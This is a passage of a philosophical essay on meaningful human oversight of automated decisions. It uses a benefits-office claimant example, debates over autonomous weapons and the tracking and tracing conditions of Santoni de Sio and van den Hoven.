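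Huq also argues that automated decisions have human reasons behind them. Designers choose the data, the features and the goal, and reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate later than a court's. But the designers finished their reasoning before Marta applied. Their reasons may justify how the system counts deposits in general without answering her point about the loan.

Huq applies the same systemic approach to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that the important question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred about Taylor, and that testing the system would usually prevent more errors than reviewing individual decisions. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision"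 instead of a human one. This may well be the better way to reduce errors, but it would do nothing for Marta, whose refusal was correct.

Huq does accept a narrower argument, which distinguishes predicting what people will do from establishing what they have done. Predictions can rest on statistics about a population, as rules on seatbelts and vaccination already do. Blame for a past act may need another kind of evidence, particularly if the decision aims to deter others. Huq explains this with an idea from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If both are wrong, the owner can put it down to bad luck, but the friend should wonder what is wrong with her eyes, because only her belief was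 based on looking at the screen.

Suppose that nine in ten claimants who receive round sums from relatives are hiding paid work. If the office accused Marta of fraud on that basis alone, it would be guessing like the laptop's owner, and would have accused her even if she were honest. A caseworker who asks to see her messages with her sister gets evidence about Marta herself. But Huq points out that a machine could receive individual evidence too, and that a human could rely on statistics. The argument therefore supports using individual evidence, and supports using a human only where a human can obtain that evidence and a machine can't.

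### A machine that takes in more

The office could install a system that reads free text. It might detect Marta's sentence about her sister, request proof of the loan, deduct the €400 and explain the remaining €60. It could do this for all 1,000 claimants and continue the questions for as long as each claimant liked, while the caseworker has less than ten minutes per claim.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable facts and leave out qualitative ones, which changes the nature of the decision. This objection is good against a system that uses only bank totals, but weaker against one that can read a letter. They also argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. That could matter in deciding whether a claimant had "good reason" to miss an appointment, but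 it matters much less in deciding whether a loan is income.

Feeding the system more data about Marta would not be enough by itself, because she still would not have had the chance to correct it. A system that changes its decision in response to what she says does give her that chance. Anyone who wants a human only for what the human does should probably accept such a system, at least for claims like hers. If they insist that a machine never really "considers" anything, they are asking for more than the function and have moved towards the strong claim.

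Henderson and Brennan-Marquez defend the strong claim by arguing that judges who could be in the other person's place are more able to show mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody can automate even in principle. Huq counters that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. There is also little room for mercy in a benefits office, where the caseworker cannot lawfully ignore the €60.

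The other reply is that role-reversibility matters in itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, denies this, holding that it serves further ends that AI judges might achieve by other means. Democratic government may therefore require it of human judges without requiring it of AI judges. If its purpose is to make judges careful, designers might find another way to make a machine careful. But no design could satisfy a requirement that people answer only to those who live under the same rules. That requirement seems a lot to demand for a sum that anyone can check. It is more plausible when the office accuses Marta of fraud, because the office is then blaming her, and a caseworker who makes that accusation could one day face it too.

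## Whether one overseer can pass all three tests

A benefits office may want fewer errors, someone to answer for its decisions and proper attention to each claimant, and having one person provide all three would be cheapest. The three tests don't rule this out. With 100 claims a month, a caseworker could spend more than an hour and a half on each, check the records, reply to what the claimant wrote and defend the decision before a tribunal. Doing all this for 1,000 claims a month is much harder, partly because there is less time for each claim and partly because each duty affects how a person performs the others.

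### An expert, an official and an interviewer

Suppose the office tries three overseers in turn. The first, an expert, reviews the system's decisions overnight, using only payslips, bank records and tax data. The expert corrects 80 of the 100 wrong decisions but wrongly changes 9 right ones, leaving 29 errors. The log records only that a review took place.

A senior official receives the decisions in ten batches of 100, with a report on the system's known faults. The official knows that about ten decisions in each batch are wrong, but not which ones, and may refuse a batch or remove any claim from it. The official signs all ten batches because refusing them would delay about 900 correct decisions, and later explains this choice to a tribunal.

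An interviewer listens to each claimant at length and takes careful notes, but has no power over the result.

| Overseer | Error correction | Accountability | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Passes: errors fall from 100 to 29 | Fails: nobody knows whom to question | Fails: the expert never sees what claimants wrote |
| Senior official | Fails: all 100 errors go out | Passes for the release of each batch: the official knew the risk, could have refused and must answer for it | Fails: the official considers nobody's circumstances |
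| Interviewer | Fails: the interviewer cannot change a decision | Fails: the interviewer could not have refused the result | Fails: nothing a claimant says can alter the result |

The interviewer fails on dignity, despite being the only person in the office who has met the claimants, because the attention test requires that something the claimant says could change the decision. If the interviewer gave the notes to a colleague who weighed them before deciding and responded to them in the letter, the two together would pass.

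The official passes only narrowly. They can explain why the office released a batch that contained errors, but may be unable to tell the tribunal why the system counted Marta's loan as income.

### Half an hour for each claim

Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 claims takes 500 hours a month. The caseworker has 160 hours, enough for 320 claims, so the office must either employ just over three caseworkers or choose which claims get the full half hour.

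Which claims the office should pick depends on the purpose. To catch errors, it should pick the doubtful ones. Marta's would probably not be among them, because her bank records put her well over the income limit. To respect dignity, the office would start with the people it is about to refuse. Hearing all 300 of them takes 150 hours and leaves about 50 seconds for each of the other 700 claims. If 40 of the 100 errors are undeserved payments, the office will still make nearly all of them.

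Giving every claim a quick look doesn't solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. The policy scholar Ben Green similarly observes that human overseers of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

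The office can save some time by holding hearings only for people who ask for them. If 200 of the 300 people facing refusal ask for a hearing, the office frees 50 hours for catching errors.

### A more accurate system

If an upgrade cut the system's errors to 10 a month, the careful caseworker's usual review would raise them to about 26. If only accuracy mattered, the office should then stop the caseworker from reviewing individual claims. But Marta would still have just as much reason to want someone to read her form, because her refusal was never one of the errors. A tribunal would also still need someone to question about the remaining errors.

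An overseer with little to correct may intervene unnecessarily. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system to feel needed.

Crootof and colleagues call it "debatably worthwhile" to sacrifice accuracy for dignity. Here the sacrifice would be 16 extra wrong decisions a month. The office could reduce that number by having a colleague check each override before it takes effect. If the colleague lets the 4 corrections through and stops 15 of the 20 wrongful reversals, 11 wrong decisions remain. Checking all 24 overrides takes 12 hours a month at half an hour each. The claimants still get proper attention, provided the colleague also considers what they wrote.

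### Fear of blame

Expecting to answer for a decision can make people more attentive and better informed, but it can also discourage overrides that would be hard to justify. Of the 16 influences on overseers that Sterz and colleagues list, accountability is the only one they mark as both a help and a hindrance.

An overseer can also be accountable and still add errors. Suppose the caseworker answers to the tribunal, but the tribunal hears only from people whose claims the office refused. The caseworker then risks blame for refusals but never for payments, so the safest course is to turn refusals into awards. If 60 of the 300 refusals are wrong and a defensive caseworker reverses half of all 300 at random, about 30 people get money they were due and 120 get money they were not. Total errors rise from 100 to 190.

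Fear of blame may also affect the letters. A caseworker who expects a tribunal to examine every sentence might use standard phrases and leave out any reply about Marta's loan.

The tribunal or an auditor could reduce these distortions by examining a random sample of all decisions, including payments and confirmations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing cases where the human agreed with the system as well as those where they disagreed. The office could also require equally detailed reasons for confirming a decision and for changing it, so that neither choice is easier, though this would take more time.

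### The claim that effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues make the best case for a single test. They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight is effective when it achieves its objective, and its main objective is to mitigate risk.
2. An overseer achieves this exactly when all four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.
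3. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of their situation and self-control.
4. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if they are morally responsible for mitigating the risk and have fitting intentions.

The conclusion follows because the third step defines "moral responsibility" as three of the four conditions in the second. If the conclusion held for every purpose, the qualities that make a caseworker good at preventing harm would also make them fair to blame. The same conditions could also cover dignity, because "fitting" intentions could include wanting to treat claimants with respect.

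A caseworker who knowingly refuses valid claims from foreigners shows that accountability does not guarantee error correction. The caseworker has power, knowledge and self-control, and a tribunal can question and punish them, so the oversight passes the accountability test even though it makes decisions worse. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar case, a racist overseer of university admissions, and can explain that the oversight is ineffective because the overseer's intentions do not fit the role.

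The expert who works overnight, by contrast, has the power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions to correct errors, and is therefore both effective and morally responsible on this account. But a claimant who wants to question the expert cannot find out who the expert is. Sterz and colleagues treat accountability as part of an overseer's working environment, not as a condition for effectiveness.

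Marta's case is harder. A caseworker might check her bank records, see that she is over the limit and leave the refusal in place without reading her statement. The decision is correct, so there was no error to prevent. A defender of the single test could reply that ignoring her is itself a harm, especially since Sterz and colleagues include risks to fundamental rights. On that view, the caseworker lacked sufficient knowledge because they did not know what Marta had written. This reply preserves the equivalence by counting inattention as one of the risks, so an office would still need the attention test to check whether it had avoided that risk.

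The definition of responsibility also depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer can be responsible for mitigating risk "or any other part of their job". A caseworker may know enough to spot a misread payslip, but not enough about the system to explain its faults to a tribunal or enough about Marta to answer her. An office that applies the four conditions for all three purposes must therefore assess the overseer's knowledge separately for each one.

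Sterz and colleagues' more cautious claim, that their conditions do not inherently conflict with other objectives, is plausible. A caseworker with few cases and a fair tribunal can serve all three purposes, and most of the conflicts come from overseers' actual working conditions.

### Humans who constitute a decision and humans who correct one

Some of the conflicts also depend on the overseer's position. Baum and Laux call a human at a gate "constitutive" and a human at a switch "corrective". These are neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. With a gate, the computer acts if the human approves, and with a switch, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. But if the caseworker falls ill, an office with a gate sends no letters, while an office with a switch sends all 1,000.

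The senior official's signature is constitutive, since Baum and Laux count any mandatory signature as constitutive, however routine. The expert's review is not constitutive if the letters go out each morning whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If the system releases each letter only after an interview, the interview is constitutive, but the interviewer has no influence on what the letter says. A required human step is therefore not enough to pass the dignity test.

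An overseer who intervenes only to correct decisions can choose which claims to examine, which suits error correction. The dignity test calls for attention to every claimant, so someone must consider every file, and files are harder to skip when each decision needs a person's approval before it takes effect. Either kind of overseer can be held accountable, although one who intervenes only to correct decisions must also answer for those they let through.

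One person can hold both positions, but Baum and Laux warn of role conflicts and automation bias. Someone whose approval keeps the process running is overseeing a process they are part of. Baum and Laux also describe a clinician who, after long use of an intensive care warning system, has come to see risk in the system's terms. The clinician can still overrule the system but no longer judges it independently. A caseworker who interviews claimants may face a different problem. Meeting Marta helps the caseworker understand her loan but may make it harder to refuse her over €60.

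### Dividing the roles among several people

Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent, higher-level overseer who looks at patterns in the decisions or checks compliance with the rules. If that is impossible, the system could at least show the caseworker where their judgement differs from independent benchmarks. Baum and Laux do not expect either measure to remove the tension entirely.

Gaube and colleagues also favour distributing oversight, provided each person has explicit tasks and goals. In one of their examples, an operator monitors individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between the operators and the developers.

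Accountability and dignity may also require people in different positions. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, notes that strict liability could make a system's owner legally responsible for its malfunctions, however far the owner is from the individual decision. Making the owner liable would not ensure that anyone hears Marta.

The benefits office could combine its three overseers. The expert would spend half an hour on each of 200 doubtful claims, the interviewer half an hour with each of the 300 people facing refusal, and the official two hours on each of ten batches. This would take 270 hours a month, compared with 500 if every claim got half an hour. The interviewer would also need the power to send a claim back for a new decision, and the office would have to record the expert's name and reasons.

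Dividing oversight among three people creates new ways to fail. Marta might tell the interviewer about the loan, but the expert might never see the notes, and the official might approve the original refusal. All three would have done their jobs, yet what she said could not have affected the decision. An auditor could detect this by picking ten statements at random and tracing each from the interview to the letter.

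### Ranking the purposes

When an overseer does not have time to serve every purpose, someone has to decide which takes priority. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role. If lawmakers are unwilling, they could require those who design or deploy a system to specify it, reward those who defend their answer well with lighter scrutiny, and either fine those who refuse or presume that they acted in bad faith.

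The right order depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues remark that incoming missiles have no right to a human decision before an automated defence system shoots them down. But they think dignity and the need for justification might support keeping human judges central to criminal sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

The benefits office could set a minimum for each purpose. For example, anyone facing refusal could ask for a hearing, and a named person would answer for every decision. The remaining hours would go to catching errors. A strict ranking would be too crude, because if error correction always came first, the caseworker could spend all 160 hours on doubtful claims and never hear anyone like Marta.

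### Regulating the whole arrangement

Lawmakers can also regulate the system, the people and the organisation together. Crootof and colleagues warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a human and overlook the new problems the combination creates. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

US railway regulation takes a broader approach. Designers of systems that automatically stop a train must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and explain what the automation has done and why. Companies must also keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. Under a similar rule, a benefits office might have to record that it expects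 caseworkers to catch 40 per cent of wrong decisions and reverse 2 per cent of right ones, then check both figures after a year.

This would make overconfidence about error correction much easier to detect, but it might do less for dignity. Crootof and colleagues take their examples from railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where the main aim is to prevent physical harm. They accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. A regulator of benefits offices would have to add requirements about hearings and reasons.

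### Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) challenges the assumption that a human overseer should be the main safeguard. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are often unable to do what such policies require of them, so requiring oversight legitimises flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. Green calls this a "loophole" in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote.

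In the benefits office, a director might hesitate to buy a system that gets one claim in ten wrong, but buy it anyway because a caseworker will check the results. If the caseworker catches few errors and a wrong refusal becomes public, the director can blame the caseworker, who becomes a moral crumple zone. The promise of human review has helped the director avoid defending the system's error rate.

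The evidence on human ability is more mixed than this argument may suggest. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before people have a clear concept of it. People who miss errors may also still be able to answer for decisions or listen to claimants. But the loophole exists for those purposes too. A director could point to a friendly interviewer who has no power as proof that the office respects people.

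Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. Second, the agency must submit this justification to democratic public review and gain approval before adopting the system. The benefits office could gather evidence by testing its caseworkers on old claims with known answers, rehearsing the questions a tribunal would ask and checking whether claimants' statements affect decisions.

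Institutional oversight can delay a system that would reduce errors. If staff would get 150 claims wrong a month without the system and the system alone would get 100 wrong, each month of delay adds 50 wrong decisions. Democratic approval may also do little to protect claimants who are few or unpopular. Even after the public has approved the system, someone still has to hear Marta's case.

Suppose the office can give its caseworker only 30 seconds per claim and no power to change the result. This caseworker cannot pass any of the three tests, so under Green's proposal the office could not use the caseworker's presence to justify the system. It would have to change the job, justify the system without a human overseer, or not use it. The public might reasonably accept fully automated appointment reminders if the office disclosed the automation and people could easily correct mistakes. For accusations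 of fraud, the office has much stronger reasons not to use the system until it can provide proper oversight.

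## The tracking and tracing conditions

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted humans to stay in charge of weapons also had several purposes, and they used one phrase, "meaningful human control", for all of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the phrase into two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires its behaviour to be traceable to a human who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

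### Three objections to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report three main ethical objections to such weapons:

1. Robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, for example between fighters and civilians, so using them may lead to more wrongful killing.
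2. Letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See is among those who hold this view.
3. After a war crime or a fatal accident, it may be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible for what the weapon did, which leaves a responsibility gap.

In a benefits office, these would be worries about errors, dignity and accountability.

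The campaign group Article 36 responded with the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of relevant decisions about military operations, and therefore morally responsible for them. The wording soon became popular. Kerstin Vignard, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, thought "control" was more precise than "loop", and liked how "meaningful" emphasized the quality of the control. But the principle came without a detailed theory of what such control is, so lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from it.

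### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on a text in September 2026. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the text defines these weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, but campaigners said it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly.

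A review conference in Geneva then ended on 21 November without a mandate to start negotiating a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

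The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC, 2026). JURIST cites a campaign coalition's count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The phrase "meaningful human control" therefore has wide diplomatic support, but the convention still has no binding rule defining it.

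### Why presence is not control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold, like the critics of nominal oversight, that a person "in the loop" may still lack control, for example because the person can change one part of a process but not a more important part. They think the word "meaningful" should rule out such cases.

The law is another reason to ask for more than human presence. Some kinds of liability require only a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that simply declared commanders responsible for whatever their weapons did would put them in a moral crumple zone, and might also struggle to prove the charges in court.

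Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to the debate on free will to work out what more is necessary. Philosophers in that debate ask what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Some think responsibility requires a special human power to escape the causes acting on us. If so, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists instead think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so they can also allow that people are responsible for some of what they do through machines.

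### Guidance control

The two conditions come from a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it, which requires two things of the mechanism that produces the action, meaning the process by which the person comes to act:

1. The mechanism is moderately reason-responsive.
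2. The mechanism is the person's own.

A mechanism is moderately reason-responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead a person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in the street needing help may recognise that they ought to go out, but stay inside because the phobia makes leaving extremely difficult. Powerful drugs, some brain injuries and coercive threats can also excuse people, because they bypass the mechanism or leave it not responsive enough to reasons.

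Under the theory, what the mechanism would do in other circumstances matters, but the person need not be able to bring them about. Those circumstances only reveal a disposition the mechanism already has, just as planted errors reveal a caseworker's dispositions.

The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own excludes brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and similar manipulation. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. For instance, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result. A coin toss does not respond to reasons, so the person's responsibility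 must come from the earlier decision to rely on it.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to tools, drawing on philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain. They reason that if a commander acts through a weapon system, the system is part of the mechanism that leads to the attack. By the same reasoning, the benefits office's computer is part of the mechanism by which the office decides claims. Their tracking condition adapts reason-responsiveness to this wider mechanism, and their tracing condition adapts ownership.

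### Nozick's conditionals and the wolf in the snow

The requirement that a machine "respond to reasons" is vague, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make it more exact. They give a counterexample to an older theory, which holds that knowledge is true, justified belief. You are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave the room to get coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same two players. The match later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and justified, but you did not know that he was the champion.

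Nozick's theory explains why. A person S knows a proposition P only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were not true, S would not believe P;
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

The television viewer fails the third condition, because they would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. The last two conditions are about what would happen in other circumstances. Together they require the belief to track the truth, much as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

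The same conditionals can describe a machine. Suppose a military system reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks this fact if it would report children when there were some and would not report any when there were none. A probabilistic system can also qualify if it is reliable enough for the purpose.

A system can have a good record while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to recognise them against many different backgrounds. No number of additional photographs of the usual kind would have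 exposed the fault.

### The tracking condition

The first necessary condition of meaningful human control is that a decision-making system be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This condition applies no matter how many devices, models or layers of software stand between the human and the final effect. Because the responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, an organisation cannot simply assume it.

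The tracking condition requires a system both to detect the facts relevant to a person's reasons and to act on those reasons. Suppose a commander's reason for holding fire is that children are near the target. The weapon has to detect the children and hold fire because of them. It fails the condition if it has perfect sensors but fires anyway, or if it would hold fire for children but cannot tell them from adults. If the figures near the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander may have a reason to attack after all, and the weapon's behaviour has to change accordingly.

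A system without this responsiveness is not under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and achieves worthy goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare it to a person on a potent drug, whose mind still causes their behaviour but does not rationally control it.

### The tracing condition

Philosophers already use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. The driver may be too drunk to control the car at the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

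Tracing gets harder when several people and a machine contribute to the outcome. Airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to these systems but can override them. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that before pilots take on the job, they should check, or have someone else check, that the equipment will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have done this but did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if nothing could have prevented it by then. But pilots must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot was not at fault and one of these people failed in their duty, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers should not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

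The second necessary condition is that a system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one human who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

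One person must meet both requirements at the same time, so two people who each meet one do not satisfy the condition.

The words "in a position to understand" are ambiguous. Read literally, they might cover a commander who has a good manual but has never opened it. Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may be out of control if commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, regardless of the regulations. They also write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A stricter reading, which requires actual understanding, fits their purpose better because a manual cannot help a commander prevent bad outcomes if the commander has not read it.

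### Control from a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept three consequences of their account that may seem surprising. One is that people can control an outcome without being near it. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. The procedure should ensure that the weapon operates only where it will behave as the commanders intend, and they are clearly responsible if they send it anywhere else.

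Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to act close to the outcome in space or time, or to be its immediate cause. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general could be ordered to consider all this and still be unable to do so.

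Because control can be exercised at a distance, designers can also keep it by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane and never meets them.

### Control in the service of bad ends

A system can also be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this case meets both conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants and responds to the commander's reasons, and the commander understands the weapon and is clearly culpable. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

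This is plausible as a view of control, since people who commit crimes deliberately are usually in control of what they do, but it makes "relevant" harder to interpret. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracking is not morally neutral, because somebody has to decide which reasons, and whose, are relevant before anyone can apply it. In the unlawful attack, the relevant reasons are those of the person who deployed the weapon, even though they are wrong. If the laws of war determined which reasons are relevant, the weapon would fail the tracking condition.

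### A gap between programmers and commanders

The third consequence is that control can be missing even if someone knows exactly what the system can do and nobody means to misuse it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap, even though each group may have done its own job in good faith.

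New liability rules alone would not close this gap, because the commanders already accept responsibility but lack a sound understanding of the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore also call for training and licensing, and for research into what operators can realistically do when a system needs them.

### Whose reasons a benefits system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whose reasons a system must track, except that they must be human reasons. They mention designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as operators. Their example of the self-driving car suggests how to choose. The car should always follow the traffic rules that the public authority has set, and sometimes unwritten conventions that serve road users, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of those rules. Applied to the benefits office, this gives roughly the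 following result:

| Whose reasons | An example | How far the system should respond |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator's | Supporting people with an income of up to €1,200, not counting loans | Fully, since these reasons define a right decision |
| The agency's | Deciding quickly and cheaply | Only as far as the law allows |
| The caseworker's | Accepting a sick child as a "good reason" for missing an appointment | Where the law leaves room for judgement |
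| The claimant's | Needing the money, and having borrowed €400 of it | To every fact that matters under the rules, but not to the wish for a particular result |

"The legislator's reasons" here means the purposes written into the law, because the members who passed it may have had many different motives.

The order matters when the reasons conflict. Suppose the director wants to save money and has the system refuse every doubtful claim. The refusals then reliably respond to a human reason, and the director may be fully aware of it. If the director's reasons are the relevant ones, the system passes the tracking condition, much like the weapon in the unlawful attack. But an agency has power over claimants only because the law grants it, so saving money by refusing people who qualify should not count as a relevant reason.

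Claimants are less clearly among the people whose reasons a system must track, because they do not design or deploy it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond to a patient's signals of distress, so the people a system affects can count too. What they are owed depends on the norms of the service.

### Which changes should change the result

An office can test tracking by changing one thing about a claim at a time. For example, the office correctly refused Marta's claim because she was €60 over the limit even without the loan. It could use variations of that claim to test two hypothetical faulty systems. System A counts every deposit as income. System B deducts loans properly, but nobody updates it when the law changes.

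| Change to Marta's case | Right result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| €500 of the €1,660 was a loan, not €400 | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| The legislator raises the limit to €1,300 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Marta moves to another district | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Both systems decide Marta's actual claim correctly. But System A's refusal is right only by luck, like the television viewer's true belief about Wimbledon. If the loan had been €100 larger, Marta would have qualified and the system would still have refused her. System B tracks the facts but not the legislator's reasons, which changed when the limit did. The last row also matters because a system that reacted to the district would be relying on an irrelevant feature, like the classifier that looked for snow.

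An average accuracy rate can hide this kind of failure. If the office's system always misreads one format of payslip, it does not track income at all for people whose employers use that format, even though it decides nine claims in ten correctly. The office could fix this without a better system by sending every claim with such a payslip to the caseworker, because tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including staff. Similarly, a road planner might give self-driving cars their own lane.

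### Who could satisfy tracing in the benefits office

Suppose the payslip fault is still there, and that four people have some part in the system:

| Person | Understands what the system can do | Understands that others may hold them responsible for its results |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | No, has seen only a summary of the plan | Partly, for the law but not for the software |
| Developer | Yes, found the payslip fault in testing | No, assumes that the office checks everything |
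| Director | No, has read only the supplier's brochure | Yes, signed the contract and reports to the minister |
| Caseworker | No, nobody has mentioned the fault | Yes, signs the letters |

Nobody in the office satisfies the tracing condition, because the developer who knows the fault is not one of the two people who accept responsibility. This is a civilian version of the gap between programmers and commanders.

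The remedy could be as simple as a meeting. If the developer explains the fault to the caseworker, and the caseworker understands how it affects claimants, one person has both kinds of understanding. The caseworker should also check beforehand, as van den Hoven asks of pilots, whether the job allows them to act properly, for example whether the screen shows the payslips and whether a changed decision takes effect. If the caseworker asks and the manager refuses to answer, responsibility for a later error may trace back to the manager.

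The developer could equally explain the fault to the director. Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so a director who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the condition for the whole office, even if the caseworker kept approving all 1,000 claims without opening a file.

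## Whether tracking and tracing can serve as a general template

One well-informed director can satisfy tracing for a whole office. Supporters of tracking and tracing see this as an advantage, because the causes of a bad decision often lie far from the person who confirms it. But it also means that an office could meet both conditions without knowing whether its caseworker does any good, or whether anyone has listened to Marta.

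### The case for the template

Tracking and tracing start with the whole system, whereas most lists of conditions for good oversight start with the overseer. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a "system" in this framework includes the people, laws and institutions around a machine. For a self-driving car, the system also covers the roads and the traffic rules. For the benefits office, it would include the caseworker's targets, the supplier's contract and the payslip formats that local employers use, any of which can lead to a wrong refusal.

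The framework also covers people other than the last human in the chain. After the Uber crash in Arizona, people could have held the safety driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators responsible. Kozlovski points out that declaring one of them responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the design must make it feasible for them to act. These requirements would help protect an untrained caseworker from becoming a moral crumple zone.

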